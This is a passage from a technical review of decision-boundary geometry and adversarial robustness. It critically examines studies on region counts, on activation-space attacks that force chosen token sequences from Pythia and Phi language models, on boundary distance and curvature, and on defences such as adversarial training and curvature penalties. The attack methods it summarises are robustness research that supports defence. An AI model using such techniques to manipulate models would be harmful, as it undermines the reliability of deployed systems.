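Fort's estimate uses a toy model. Suppose $N$ regions surround each image, each with one of $C$ labels.

1. A change that moves an image into one of these regions gives it the chosen label with probability $1/C$.
2. If the labels are independent from image to image, the same change gives all $n$ images their chosen labels with probability $(1/C)^n$.
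3. With $N$ regions to try, the expected number of successes is $N/C^n$, which must be at least about 1 for a suitable change to exist.

If $n$ is the largest number of images that one change can move, then

$$N \approx C^n = \exp(n \log C)$$

With 100 images and 10 classes, there are $10^{100}$ regions around each image. The main experiment uses 160 images and 1,000 classes, which gives $10^{480}$.

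A test in which Fort attacked 64 noisy copies of one image partly supports step 2. Moving the copies to 64 different labels was as easy as moving distinct images, but only once the noise was so strong that the network gave the original label almost no probability. The neighbourhoods of nearby points are therefore far from independent, while those of unrelated photographs may be nearly independent. The model also assumes that all labels are equally common around an image. If some are rarer, a typical random set of targets is harder to reach, and the formula underestimates the number of regions.

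Step 3 has a more serious problem, because it treats the number of different changes one can try as the number of regions around one image. Suppose there are only two classes and the boundary near each of 100 images is a single flat surface, so each image has two regions around it. If the 100 surfaces face in independent directions, a single change added to all the images can put each one on whichever side one chooses. All $2^{100}$ combinations of labels are then possible, so the formula gives about $10^{30}$ regions around each image instead of two. The change need not be very long, since one slightly longer than $10m$ flips all 100 labels if the surfaces are at right angles to each other and every image has an input margin of $m$.

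Fort's success with random targets suggests that a whole batch can have a huge number of label combinations, but it doesn't establish how many regions surround any one image.

He has more direct evidence that the neighbourhood of a single image is complicated. Along one straight line from a picture of an aeroplane, he made the label pass through five chosen classes. He also found a flat slice of image space that has the labels he chose at 288 points. In this slice, the inputs labelled "laptop" spell the letters AGI and those labelled "turtle" outline a tortoise, on a background of "daisy". A convex region would appear in such a slice as a single convex patch, so these regions can't be convex. But a few hundred points are far too few to confirm an estimate of $10^{100}$ regions.

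### Why the count says little about distance

Even if the estimate were right, it wouldn't determine any input margin, because a region's size has only a weak effect on distance in high dimensions, as in the theorems on volume. If $10^{100}$ regions divide a ball in 3,072 dimensions equally, each has the same volume as a ball with 93% of the original radius. For $10^{480}$ regions in the 150,528 dimensions of a 224-pixel image, the figure is 99%. The regions can't all be round, since balls of that size would overlap, so their shapes must bring the boundaries close to most points. Measuring how much of an image's surroundings each label occupies requires sampling those surroundings directly.

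Fort argues that the number of regions makes it virtually impossible to defend a network by adding every misclassified neighbour to the training set. This is true of a defence that has to cover each neighbour individually, but adversarial training doesn't, because each training step adjusts weights that affect the boundary everywhere. Carlini and colleagues proved that it moved a small network's boundary away from particular images.

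### Separate cells or parts of one region

Fort calls his regions "cells", but the experiment doesn't show that they are separate, because two patches with the same label might join somewhere else in image space. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, asked whether two inputs with the same label can be joined by a continuous path along which the label never changes. They searched for such paths as chains of straight segments. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, cite a 2018 study by the same group as finding that decision regions are connected but not convex.

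Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues found similar paths in GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks* (2024). They took two images that the network confidently assigned to the same class and found the point of highest loss on the straight line between them. They then moved that point at right angles to the line until its loss was low. The two straight segments joining the images to the moved point usually formed a path with a loss below 0.001, or a probability above 99.9% for the class.

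The method also worked for adversarial examples, although the paths needed more bends. For example, it connected a picture of a revolver, altered so that the network labelled it "golf ball", to a real picture of a golf ball. Across 5,000 pairs of each kind, the highest loss along the straight line between the two images averaged 2.27 when both were real and 5.82 when one was adversarial. Vrabel and colleagues conjecture that inputs with the same prediction are connected even in untrained networks, and sketch a proof.

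They checked these paths only at sampled points, so they could have missed a narrow gap. But if the result holds in general, a classifier with ten classes might have only ten decision cells, each with a vast number of branches, and Fort's count would be a count of branches. The distinction doesn't affect an image's robustness, because a nearby branch is equally dangerous whether or not it joins the rest of its region far away.

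### Input dimension and the number of classes

Later in 2023, *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) suggested that networks are vulnerable because their inputs have many more dimensions than their outputs. CIFAR-10, for example, has 3,072 input dimensions and only ten classes. Fort argues that when there are fewer classes than dimensions, cells of every class tend to be neighbours, so an attacker can find any label nearby. A cell need not touch cells of most other classes once classes outnumber dimensions.

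This is a hypothesis about typical arrangements, and geometry doesn't guarantee it. Even in three dimensions, one can arrange any number of convex cells so that every two share a face.

Image classifiers have too few classes to test the idea, so Fort used language models. A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. It first turns each of those tokens into an activation vector, a list of $d$ numbers. Fort treated the model as a classifier whose input is a set of activation vectors and whose "class" is the exact sequence of tokens that follows. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{4700}$ possible sequences of 1,000 tokens. He could therefore vary the number of classes by changing the length of the sequence, and the input dimension by changing how many vectors the attacker controlled.

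Let $a$ be the number of controlled vectors and $t_{\max}$ the length of the random target sequence at which the success rate falls to one half. The hypothesis predicts that $t_{\max}$ is proportional to $a$. Controlling only a fraction $f$ of the numbers in each vector should reduce it by that factor, and requiring the same change to work on $n$ different texts should divide it by $n$:

$$t_{\max} = \kappa\,\frac{f a}{n}$$

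The constant $\kappa$ is the number of output tokens that one activation vector can determine. Fort tried 12 combinations of $a$, $f$ and $n$ on Pythia-1.4B, a model with 1.4 billion parameters, and the results lay close to this line with $\kappa$ at about 128.

To compare models, he converted both sides to bits. An activation vector contains $d$ numbers of 16 bits each, and one token from a vocabulary of size $V$ takes $\log_2 V$ bits, or about 15.6 here. The attack resistance is the number of input bits the attacker must control for each output bit:

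$$\chi = \frac{16\,d}{\kappa \log_2 V}$$

| Model | Dimension $d$ | Output tokens per vector, $\kappa$ | Resistance $\chi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |

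The resistance varies more than threefold across the eight models. Fort describes it as remarkably constant, at about 16 to 25, but that range fits only the Pythia models. Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 have the same dimension and number of parameters, yet their resistances differ by a factor of 1.8, so resistance also depends on something other than dimension.

Fort also used Pythia-70M to compare control of activation vectors with control of input tokens. A token carries far fewer bits than an activation vector, and the hypothesis predicts that it should be about 500 times less powerful. Fort measured a factor of about 200. The resistance, or the number of bits the attacker needed per output bit, was 8.3 for tokens and 21.7 for activations, while the hypothesis predicts equal values.

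### What the language-model law measures

Unlike most tests on images, these experiments put no limit on the size of the change. They show which outputs an attacker can reach from anywhere in activation space, but not how far a typical input lies from a boundary. A linear law would also follow from capacity alone, because a vector with a fixed number of usable bits can select only a limited number of tokens, and two such vectors can select twice as many, however the cells are arranged.

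In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) studied nearly the same quantity as a compression problem. They placed an adjustable vector in front of a text, kept the model's weights fixed, and looked for the longest text the model could reproduce from that vector with 99% of tokens correct. This length grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 512 tokens from one vector and 7,168 from 16, which is 14 times as many.

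One vector was enough for 65 tokens of random words in Pythia-160M, 72 in Pythia-410M and 139 in Pythia-1.4B. Fort's values of $\kappa$ for these models are 36, 70 and 128. The results agree well for the two larger models, given that the studies used different texts and criteria for success. Both studies also found that Pythia-2.8B did worse than Pythia-1.4B despite its longer vectors.

The resistance varies even more once other models are included. Llama-3.2-1B's vectors are the same length as Pythia-1.4B's, but one vector could store 316 tokens of random words. Fort's formula gives Llama-3.2-1B a resistance of about 6, compared with 15 for Pythia-1.4B in the same experiment. Kuratov and colleagues suggest that the quality of a model's training affects how much of a vector's capacity it can use.

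The law is therefore well supported as a statement about control, but the claim about neighbouring cells is untested. If that claim were correct, classifiers with larger output spaces, such as those that use error-correcting codes, would have an advantage.

### Measuring spread instead of counting

Salvatore and colleagues returned to images with another measure of size. For each class, they considered all inputs to which a network gives that class a probability above 90%. They drew samples by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the probability passed this threshold. From the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along their principal directions, they computed the participation ratio

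$$\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

which is 1 if all the variation is along one direction and equals the full dimension if it is the same along every direction.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. The network was 94.78% accurate on unchanged images, but its robust accuracy at an l-infinity limit of 8/255 was zero. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower ratios, and the most robust had ratios of around 250. But the relation is loose, since one network with 43% robust accuracy still had ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, depending on the class.

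Salvatore and colleagues conclude that a region which extends in nearly all directions fills so much of the space that every image is close to it. In support, they found that the squared distance from random noise to the region fell from about 600 to almost zero as the participation ratio rose. But the two measurements aren't independent. Random noise itself has a participation ratio of nearly 3,072. If the region is close, a search that starts from noise stops almost immediately, so the samples are still mostly noise and have a high ratio for that reason. The correlation could therefore arise because a nearby region produces a high ratio, rather than because a region that extends in more directions is closer.

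### Activation regions are not decision cells

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *On the Relationship Between Adversarial Robustness and Decision Region in Deep Neural Network*, also related the number of regions to robustness, but they counted a different kind of region. They grouped inputs by which units are on in the last layer before the logits. They call each group a "decision region", but "activation region" is clearer, because inputs in the same group can have different labels. Suppose the layer has two units, and the first gives the cat score and the second the dog score. When both are on, the label depends on which score is larger, so a decision boundary runs through that activation region. A single decision cell can also contain many activation regions.

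Most activation regions contain no training image, so Park and colleagues counted only those that do and divided that count by the number of training images. A ratio of 1 means every image has its own on-off pattern. Two networks of the same design, trained on CIFAR-10 with different batch sizes, had similar test accuracy but ratios of 0.99 and 0.007. With 50,000 training images, that is about 49,500 patterns for one network and 350 for the other. The network with fewer patterns was more robust to every attack they tried.

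Across 947 networks of three designs, trained on three image collections, a lower ratio in most cases went with higher accuracy under attack. The networks were harder to fool on test images whose pattern also occurred among the training images.

Park and colleagues used this finding to design a training method that pulls the images of each class towards the most common activation region for that class. They compared it with normal and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using a 20-step gradient attack with an l-infinity limit of about 8/255:

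| Network | Training | Accuracy on unchanged images | Accuracy under attack | Patterns per training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-6 | Normal | 77.9% | 38.8% | 0.101 |
| CNN-6 | Adversarial | 70.7% | 53.8% | 0.099 |
| CNN-6 | New method | 80.4% | 54.5% | 0.017 |
| VGG-16 | Normal | 80.3% | 39.9% | 0.115 |
| VGG-16 | Adversarial | 75.2% | 58.2% | 0.069 |
| VGG-16 | New method | 79.1% | 61.1% | 0.031 |
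| ResNet-18 | Normal | 77.0% | 33.5% | 0.065 |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 73.0% | 50.7% | 0.046 |
| ResNet-18 | New method | 76.4% | 50.5% | 0.038 |

Under the 20-step attack, the new method seems to match adversarial training with a fraction of the computation and better accuracy on unchanged images. However, the attack probably missed many perturbations that cause misclassification, because the normally trained networks in this table keep 33% to 40% accuracy under it, whereas the standard network that Salvatore and colleagues examined keeps none at essentially the same limit under a stronger set of attacks.

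Gradient masking is a likely cause. Park and colleagues report that some of their attacks failed because the gradient was exactly zero. They also found that networks are more confident about images in the most common activation regions, and very high confidence can make the gradient vanish. A low count might therefore coincide with failed attacks even when the decision boundary hasn't moved.

The results for CNN-6 are also evidence that the number of patterns does not cause robustness. Adversarial training raised that network's accuracy under attack by 15 percentage points but barely changed the ratio, which was 0.101 without adversarial training and 0.099 with it.

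## Measuring the boundary around real images

We can't determine how far an image is from the boundary by counting the nearby regions or measuring how widely they spread. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured that distance directly, in up to 50 perpendicular directions from each of 100 photographs. They also measured how sharply the boundary bends, which earlier researchers had linked to fragility.

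### Finding the nearest directions one at a time

Paiton and colleagues repeat an ordinary attack with a growing list of conditions:

1. Find the shortest change that gives the image a wrong label while every colour value stays between 0 and 1.
2. Find the shortest such change at right angles to the first.
3. Continue in the same way, with each new change at right angles to all the earlier ones.

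In each search, a standard optimiser looks for the change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{L(x+\delta)} + \gamma\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2$$

where $L$ is the network's loss for the correct label. The first term shrinks as the network becomes more wrong, and the second shrinks as the change gets shorter. The program tunes the weight $\gamma$ as it runs.

The second search has to look for a change perpendicular to the first, because otherwise it would return almost the same change. Two earlier methods also started from perpendicular changes, but then cut off any colour values outside the permitted range, which alters a change's direction. Paiton and colleagues checked both methods on 100 handwritten digits and found no pair of changes that was still exactly perpendicular. Their own search keeps the changes perpendicular by enforcing the colour range and the right angle together.

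The first $n$ directions span an $n$-dimensional subspace, which contains every change made by combining them. To test whether the boundary is also close between these directions, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random directions in each subspace and located the boundary along each one by binary search.

The experiment used two CIFAR-10 classifiers, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70, each in a normally trained and an adversarially trained version. The networks correctly classified all 100 test images, ten from each class. The search found 50 directions for every image.

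### How quickly the boundary recedes

The table gives the share of the 100 images that ResNet-50 still labels correctly after a change of a given l2 length in the first, second or tenth direction. (The paper multiplies these shares by the network's accuracy on unchanged images, and the table reverses this.)

| Length of change | Normal, 1st direction | Normal, 2nd | Normal, 10th | Adversarial, 1st | Adversarial, 2nd | Adversarial, 10th |
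|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 66% | 88% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 5% | 11% | 88% | 98% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 72% | 93% | 96% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 60% | 81% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 6% | 19% |

For the normally trained network, even the tenth direction leads to a wrong label within 0.25 for 89 of the 100 images. Spread evenly over the image, a change of that length alters each colour value by little more than one brightness step. Adversarial training moves the boundary several times farther away in every direction listed. (The paper's abstract can be read as reporting a decrease in distance, but the measurements show an increase.)

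The distance keeps growing up to the 50th direction, but more and more slowly. Paiton and colleagues judge that the changes become noticeable at around the 20th direction for the adversarially trained network and only beyond the 50th for the normal one. Between the directions, the boundary is usually at a similar distance, but for a minority of images it is much farther away.

These in-between distances exclude every random direction in which the image reaches the limits of brightness before the boundary. In some subspaces, this removes up to 60% of the directions for the normal network and up to 40% for the adversarially trained one. The averages therefore understate the distance to the boundary in a typical direction within the subspace.

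If the boundary were flat, a perfect search would instead find only one direction that reaches it. That direction would point straight at the boundary, so every direction at right angles to it would run parallel to the boundary. A linear classifier with ten classes has nine flat boundaries between an image's class and the others, so the search would end after at most nine directions.

Finding 50 directions for every image therefore suggests that the boundary bends, but doesn't prove it, because an approximate search can return directions that meet the boundary at a slant. Fifty mutually perpendicular directions can all reach a single flat boundary at about seven times the input margin (the square root of 50). The curvature measurements are better evidence of whether the boundary bends.

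The training method affected the distance to the boundary far more than the architecture did. The two normally trained networks gave nearly the same results. Among the adversarially trained networks, the boundary was farther away for WideResNet-70, but this difference was small compared with the gap between normal and adversarial training. Both architectures are ResNets, so the comparison covers only a narrow range of architectures.

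The comparison also shows that a region's volume doesn't determine the margin. A normal and an adversarially trained network both divide the same cube among ten classes, so the average region of each fills a tenth of it. Yet a change of length 0.5 is enough to fool the normal ResNet-50 on all 100 images and the adversarially trained one on only 28.

### Which labels lie nearby

Each of the 50 directions leads to a wrong label. Paiton and colleagues measured the variety of these labels by their entropy, $-\sum p \log p$, where $p$ is the share of directions that lead to a given label. The entropy is zero if every direction leads to the same label and highest if the directions are evenly divided among the nine wrong labels.

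| Class of the image | ResNet-50, normal | ResNet-50, adversarial | WideResNet-70, normal | WideResNet-70, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 1.70 | 1.81 | 1.83 | 1.84 |
| Car | 1.01 | 1.26 | 1.47 | 1.44 |
| Bird | 1.72 | 1.59 | 1.69 | 1.63 |
| Cat | 1.56 | 1.97 | 1.53 | 1.41 |
| Deer | 1.41 | 1.98 | 1.55 | 1.80 |
| Dog | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.49 | 1.61 |
| Frog | 1.12 | 1.51 | 1.23 | 1.38 |
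| Horse | 1.63 | 1.78 | 1.65 | 1.95 |
| Ship | 1.74 | 1.39 | 1.78 | 1.77 |
| Truck | 1.79 | 1.88 | 1.68 | 1.79 |

On ResNet-50, adversarial training increased the variety of nearby labels for every class except bird and ship. Paiton and colleagues conclude that the labels near an image depend less on which classes resemble each other after this training. However, the changes to the images seemed to become more meaningful. For example, some pictures of boats that the network came to label "car" had acquired wheel-like shapes.

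The second network gives weaker support. Variety rose for only six classes, and it fell for cats, although it had risen a lot for them on ResNet-50. Each class had only ten images, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

### Isolated pockets or connected regions

Paiton and colleagues find that the distance to the boundary rises smoothly from one direction to the next, and that the boundary is usually close between the directions that lead to wrong labels. They present these distances as evidence against an older idea, which they trace to Szegedy and colleagues, that adversarial examples are isolated points. If they were isolated, random combinations of the directions that lead to wrong labels would mostly miss them, and the distances would vary erratically.

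This is convincing for the subspaces examined, but each has only 50 of the image space's 3,072 dimensions, or 1.6%. The projection of a random change onto such a subspace is about an eighth as long as the change itself. Adversarial examples can therefore fill a continuous area close to an image and still be extremely rare among random changes to it.

The search is also greedy. It fixes each direction before looking for the next, so a poor early choice restricts all the later ones. Every distance it finds is only an upper limit.

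The evidence comes mainly from 100 small photographs. When Paiton and colleagues repeated the search on MNIST digits, they found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the images. In the six-dimensional subspaces of the normal network, 90% of the random directions met the boundary only outside the permitted brightness range. They report broadly similar trends for the digits, but the boundary can be measured much less extensively around a digit than around a photograph.

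In 2017, *Classification regions of deep neural networks* had already found evidence that isolated pockets were unlikely by searching for paths along which the label stays constant. If the straight line between two inputs left their decision region, Fawzi's group moved its midpoint by the shortest change that restored the label. They then repeated this on each half of the path until every point they sampled had the right label.

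They tested 1,000 pairs of each of three kinds on CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier: two real images, a real image and an adversarial example, and a real image and altered random noise. The search found a path for every pair. A random point on the straight line between two real images with the same label also had that label about 80% of the time, but random mixtures of five or more such images usually didn't.

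### How much the boundary bends

The boundary between the correct class $i$ and another class $j$ is the surface where the score difference $F = f_i - f_j$ is zero. If we take a small step along this surface where it bends, the line perpendicular to it tilts. The shape operator is the matrix that maps each small step to the resulting tilt.

The eigenvalues of this matrix are the principal curvatures, and its eigenvectors are the directions to which they belong. A boundary in 3,072 dimensions has 3,071 of them. On a sphere of radius 5, every principal curvature has size 1/5, and on a flat surface they are all zero. Along a direction $v$ of length 1 within the surface, the size of the curvature is

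$$\frac{\lvert v^{\mathsf T} H v\rvert}{\lVert\nabla F\rVert_2}$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $F$. A score difference that changes direction quickly compared with its slope therefore produces a sharply bent boundary.

Curvature is hard to measure in a ReLU network because the boundary consists of flat pieces joined at corners, and the network's second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Paiton and colleagues therefore trained networks with smooth units for the curvature measurements, with little loss of accuracy. They measured curvature for 50 images, in ten directions each, and ran a smaller check on WideResNet-70 with ten images.

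Fawzi's group had measured curvature in 2017 around 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using two older networks called LeNet and NiN. At the nearest point of the boundary, the great majority of the principal curvatures were close to zero and only a few were large. The strongly curved directions were also similar from image to image. The researchers combined the most curved directions around 100 training images into a shared subspace of 200 dimensions, and on LeNet, noise within this subspace caused far more errors than equally long noise at right angles to it. This table gives the length of the part of each kind of change that lies in the subspace, as a fraction of the whole length:

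| Kind of change | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The results of Paiton and colleagues agree with this. The boundary curved much more within the subspaces their search found than within random ones. It also curved more where an adversarial change crossed it than where a path between two test images did. Adversarial training flattened the boundary, most clearly in the subspaces from the search.

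Both groups report that negative curvatures outweigh positive ones near images in normally trained networks. These may not be the same finding, because the groups' printed formulas have opposite signs. In Paiton and colleagues' convention, a positive curvature means the boundary curls around the image.

The small number of curved directions also helps explain why a deep network, like a linear classifier, tolerates noise much larger than the smallest adversarial change. In their theorem on noise, Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature at each boundary point by the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays on one side of it, then use the smallest of these balls. If an attacker controls 250 random dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the theorem requires this ball's radius to be about 80 times the input margin. The requirement is far stricter for a single random direction.

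The measured distances averaged within about 10% of the prediction, even though a few sharply curved directions at one point would violate this condition. This is probably because a random change has only a very small component along the few curved directions, so the boundary it meets is almost flat.

### Penalising curvature during training

If a curved boundary makes a network fragile, training the network to have a flatter boundary should make it more robust. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, though they used the curvature of the loss, which is easier to compute than that of the boundary.

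The experiment started with a normally trained ResNet-18 and continued its training on adversarial examples for 20 passes through CIFAR-10. This greatly reduced the curvature of the loss, averaged over 100 test images. With an l-infinity limit of 4/255, the original network was 38.0% accurate under a one-step attack and 0.2% accurate under a 20-step attack. After the extra training, it was 61.0% and 56.9% accurate. When the loss is nearly linear, the first gradient already points in almost the best direction, so the other 19 steps add little.

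A short calculation shows why curvature shortens the distance. Suppose the network makes an error once its loss has risen by $c$. Let $\lVert g\rVert$ be the slope of the loss at the image and $\nu$ the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives. If the loss is quadratic near the image, a change of length $r$ raises it by at most $\lVert g\rVert r + \tfrac12\nu r^2$. Setting this equal to $c$ gives a lower limit on the distance to an error:

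$$r \ge \frac{\lVert g\rVert}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\lVert g\rVert^2}}-1\right)$$

When $c$ and the slope are both 1, the limit is 1 with no curvature, 1/2 when $\nu = 4$ and 1/3 when $\nu = 12$. The limit is exact when the gradient points in the most curved direction. On CIFAR-10, the cosine between the gradient and the most curved direction averaged 0.43 before the adversarial training and 0.90 after, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

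This result is compatible with the suggestion by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues that networks are fragile because they are too linear. A linear classifier can have a very small input margin, as the hand calculation for cats and dogs showed. With the slope held fixed, as it is in this calculation, upward curvature makes the margin even smaller.

To penalise curvature, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compare the gradient at an image with the gradient a short step $h$ away, in a direction $z$ where they expect the loss to bend strongly. They add the squared difference to the training loss:

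$$\frac{1}{h^2}\,\bigl\lVert \nabla \ell(x+hz)-\nabla \ell(x)\bigr\rVert^2$$

The accuracies below are for CIFAR-10, under a 20-step attack with a limit of 8/255:

| Training | ResNet-18, unchanged images | ResNet-18, under attack | WideResNet, unchanged images | WideResNet, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94.9% | 0.0% | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| Curvature penalty | 81.2% | 36.3% | 83.1% | 41.4% |
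| Adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% | 87.3% | 45.8% |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the penalty comparable to adversarial training, although it is 7.4 points behind on one network and 4.4 on the other. The penalty doesn't train the network on adversarial examples, so the table is good evidence that lower curvature is a cause of robustness and not just a side effect. Adversarial training may have some other benefit as well. Gradient masking is less of a worry than with most defences, because gradient attacks work best when the loss is nearly linear, provided the slope doesn't vanish.

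Multiplying every logit by ten changes the curvature of the loss but leaves the boundary where it is, so a change in loss curvature doesn't show that the boundary has changed shape. Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary itself and showed that adversarial training flattens it.

### Margins at different image frequencies

*Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) found, in experiments with image frequencies, that the boundary is close to an image along the features a network uses to tell classes apart and far away in other directions.

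The first test used artificial data with 100 dimensions, where the two classes differed along one direction and the other 99 contained only noise. A network with ten hidden layers classified every test point correctly. The median margin was 2.5 along the useful direction, 12.4 within the other 99 dimensions, and 102 within a random three-dimensional subspace of those 99.

Nobody knows the useful directions for photographs in advance, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues separated changes by frequency. Low-frequency changes brighten or darken broad areas, and high-frequency changes alternate from one pixel to the next. They restricted the DeepFool attack to one narrow band of frequencies at a time and recorded the smallest change that altered the classifier's label.

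For networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet, the margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones. For CIFAR-10, they were more even across frequencies, which suggests that the network used fine detail as well as broad shapes.

Two experiments tested whether the data caused this pattern. In the first, the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks on the altered images. For MNIST and ImageNet, the small margins moved to the high frequencies, although the new pattern wasn't the exact reverse of the original. The network's design therefore can't fully explain the pattern.

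The second experiment used CIFAR-10 training images with the high frequencies removed. A network trained on these blurred images had large margins at high frequencies, and its accuracy on the original test images was only about three percentage points lower. But a network trained on the original images was only 27.45% accurate on blurred ones. Its boundary was so close to the images in the high-frequency directions that removing fine detail often moved them across it.

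Adversarial training increased the margins most at high frequencies, even though the changes used in training were almost entirely low-frequency. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues think that these small changes to the training images hide some features from the network, so it no longer forms a boundary along them.

They support this with a second artificial task in which a network could separate the classes using either of two features. One feature placed the classes in alternating layers 10 units apart, which allowed a margin of up to 5. The other allowed a single flat cut, but with only a small gap between the classes. When the gap parameter was below 0.2, the network used the layers. Above 0.5, it switched abruptly to the flat cut, although this left a margin of only about 0.5. The network classified the data perfectly in both cases, so ordinary training doesn't necessarily choose the boundary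 with the largest input margin, even when that margin is far larger than the alternative.

Altering a few training images can also change the boundary near them. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, replaced 100 of its training images with adversarial versions and trained it a little longer. The boundary moved much farther away from those 100 images in the direction of the original attack, but changed far less around 1,000 images they had left unchanged. Test accuracy stayed at 90%.

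### Estimating the boundary's surface volume

A heavily folded boundary has more surface than a smooth one. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, estimate the amount of surface in a chosen part of input space. ("Volume" here means the high-dimensional equivalent of area.)

Burfitt and colleagues use a formula that Hermann Weyl published in 1939. If we thicken a surface by a small distance $\varepsilon$ on both sides, the volume of the resulting layer is about $2\varepsilon$ times the area of the surface. They estimate the layer's volume by drawing 100,000 random points and counting how many lie within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary. The number of points needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the dimension.

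To decide whether a point lies within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary, they apply a one-step gradient attack and see whether the label changes. This attack limits the l-infinity norm, whereas Weyl's formula uses l2 distance. For a randomly oriented flat boundary in many dimensions, the ratio between the two distances is nearly constant, so one can still compare networks. (The published theorem gives a ratio of about 0.8, which is impossible because an l2 distance is never the shorter of the two. It omits a factor of $\sqrt n$, and the ratio for a CIFAR-10 image is about 44. The mistake doesn't affect the comparisons.)

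Burfitt and colleagues report results for two parts of the input space: cubes around the training images, and cubes around points where a straight line between two training images of different classes crosses the boundary. They also tried the whole space of images but found the results too noisy to be useful.

They trained small networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The networks' dropout rate, the share of units randomly switched off at each training step, ranged from zero to one half, with ten networks at each setting.

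In convolutional networks, the standard type for images, the boundary around the training images had the least surface at or slightly below the dropout rate that gave the best test accuracy. The surface between classes generally grew as dropout increased. These results support only a loose link between less surface and higher accuracy, and only for the surface around the training images. Burfitt and colleagues make a stronger claim, describing surface volume in convolutional networks as inversely proportional to accuracy. In fully connected networks, the pattern varied with the image collection and even the training algorithm.

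The one-step attack fails where the gradient is close to zero, and Burfitt and colleagues found that this happens more often in networks trained for a long time. In most of their experiments, they also trained networks with higher dropout rates for longer. Some of the differences in estimated surface could therefore come from failed attacks, just as gradient masking can make a defence look robust.

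The experiments didn't measure robustness, and the random points are far from the images. Even in the smallest cubes used for CIFAR-10, which allow each colour value to vary by 0.05, a typical point is an l2 distance of 1.6 from the image at the centre. In the normally trained ResNet-50 that Paiton and colleagues examined, the boundary was within 0.25 of 98 out of 100 images. The estimate therefore describes the area around very noisy images and could miss a boundary right next to the original.

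A boundary with a small surface can still be close to the images. The linear classifier for cats and dogs has a flat boundary with very little surface, but a change of two and a half brightness steps is enough to cross it.

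## Nearest-neighbour cells as a model for robust boundaries

The boundary of a normally trained network lies very close to most images, but the training examples don't require this. A classifier could instead place its boundary halfway between examples with different labels. The simplest such classifier is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. Researchers have used it as a model of a robust boundary and as the basis for a defence, but its guarantees hold only if every image it might be given is close to a training example.

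### The boundary halfway between examples

The Voronoi cell of a training example is the set of inputs closer to it than to any other training example. Suppose there are only two examples, a cat and a dog, a distance $D$ apart. Their cells meet halfway between them, on the flat surface of points equally far from both, so each example has an input margin of $D/2$. No boundary can give both examples a larger margin, because the label has to change somewhere on the line between them.

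With more examples, the cells fill the whole input space, and each class's decision region consists of the cells whose examples have that label. Every training example has an input margin of at least half its distance to the nearest example with a different label.

The guarantee for a new input is weaker. Let $a$ be its distance to the nearest example with the right label and $b$ its distance to the nearest example with a wrong label. A change of length $r$ can increase $a$ by at most $r$ and decrease $b$ by at most $r$, so the classifier still gives the right label if $r$ is below $(b-a)/2$. If $b$ is smaller than $a$, the classifier is already wrong.

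The position of the halfway boundary also depends on the norm. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved this for two classes on concentric spheres in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018). If the spheres have radii 1 and 3 in 3,072 dimensions, the l2 halfway boundary is a sphere of radius 2, at a distance of 1 from both classes. By their formula, the l-infinity halfway boundary comes within an l2 distance of about 0.05 of the inner sphere. A network that learned the best boundary for one norm could therefore be fragile in the other.

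### Directions off the data surface

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell assume that the images of each class lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. For example, photographs of one cup that differ only in camera angle and lighting would form a surface of a few dimensions. If the surface has $k$ dimensions and the input space has $d$, then $d-k$ independent directions lead off the surface. The training examples all lie on the surface, so they contain no information about where the boundary should be in those directions.

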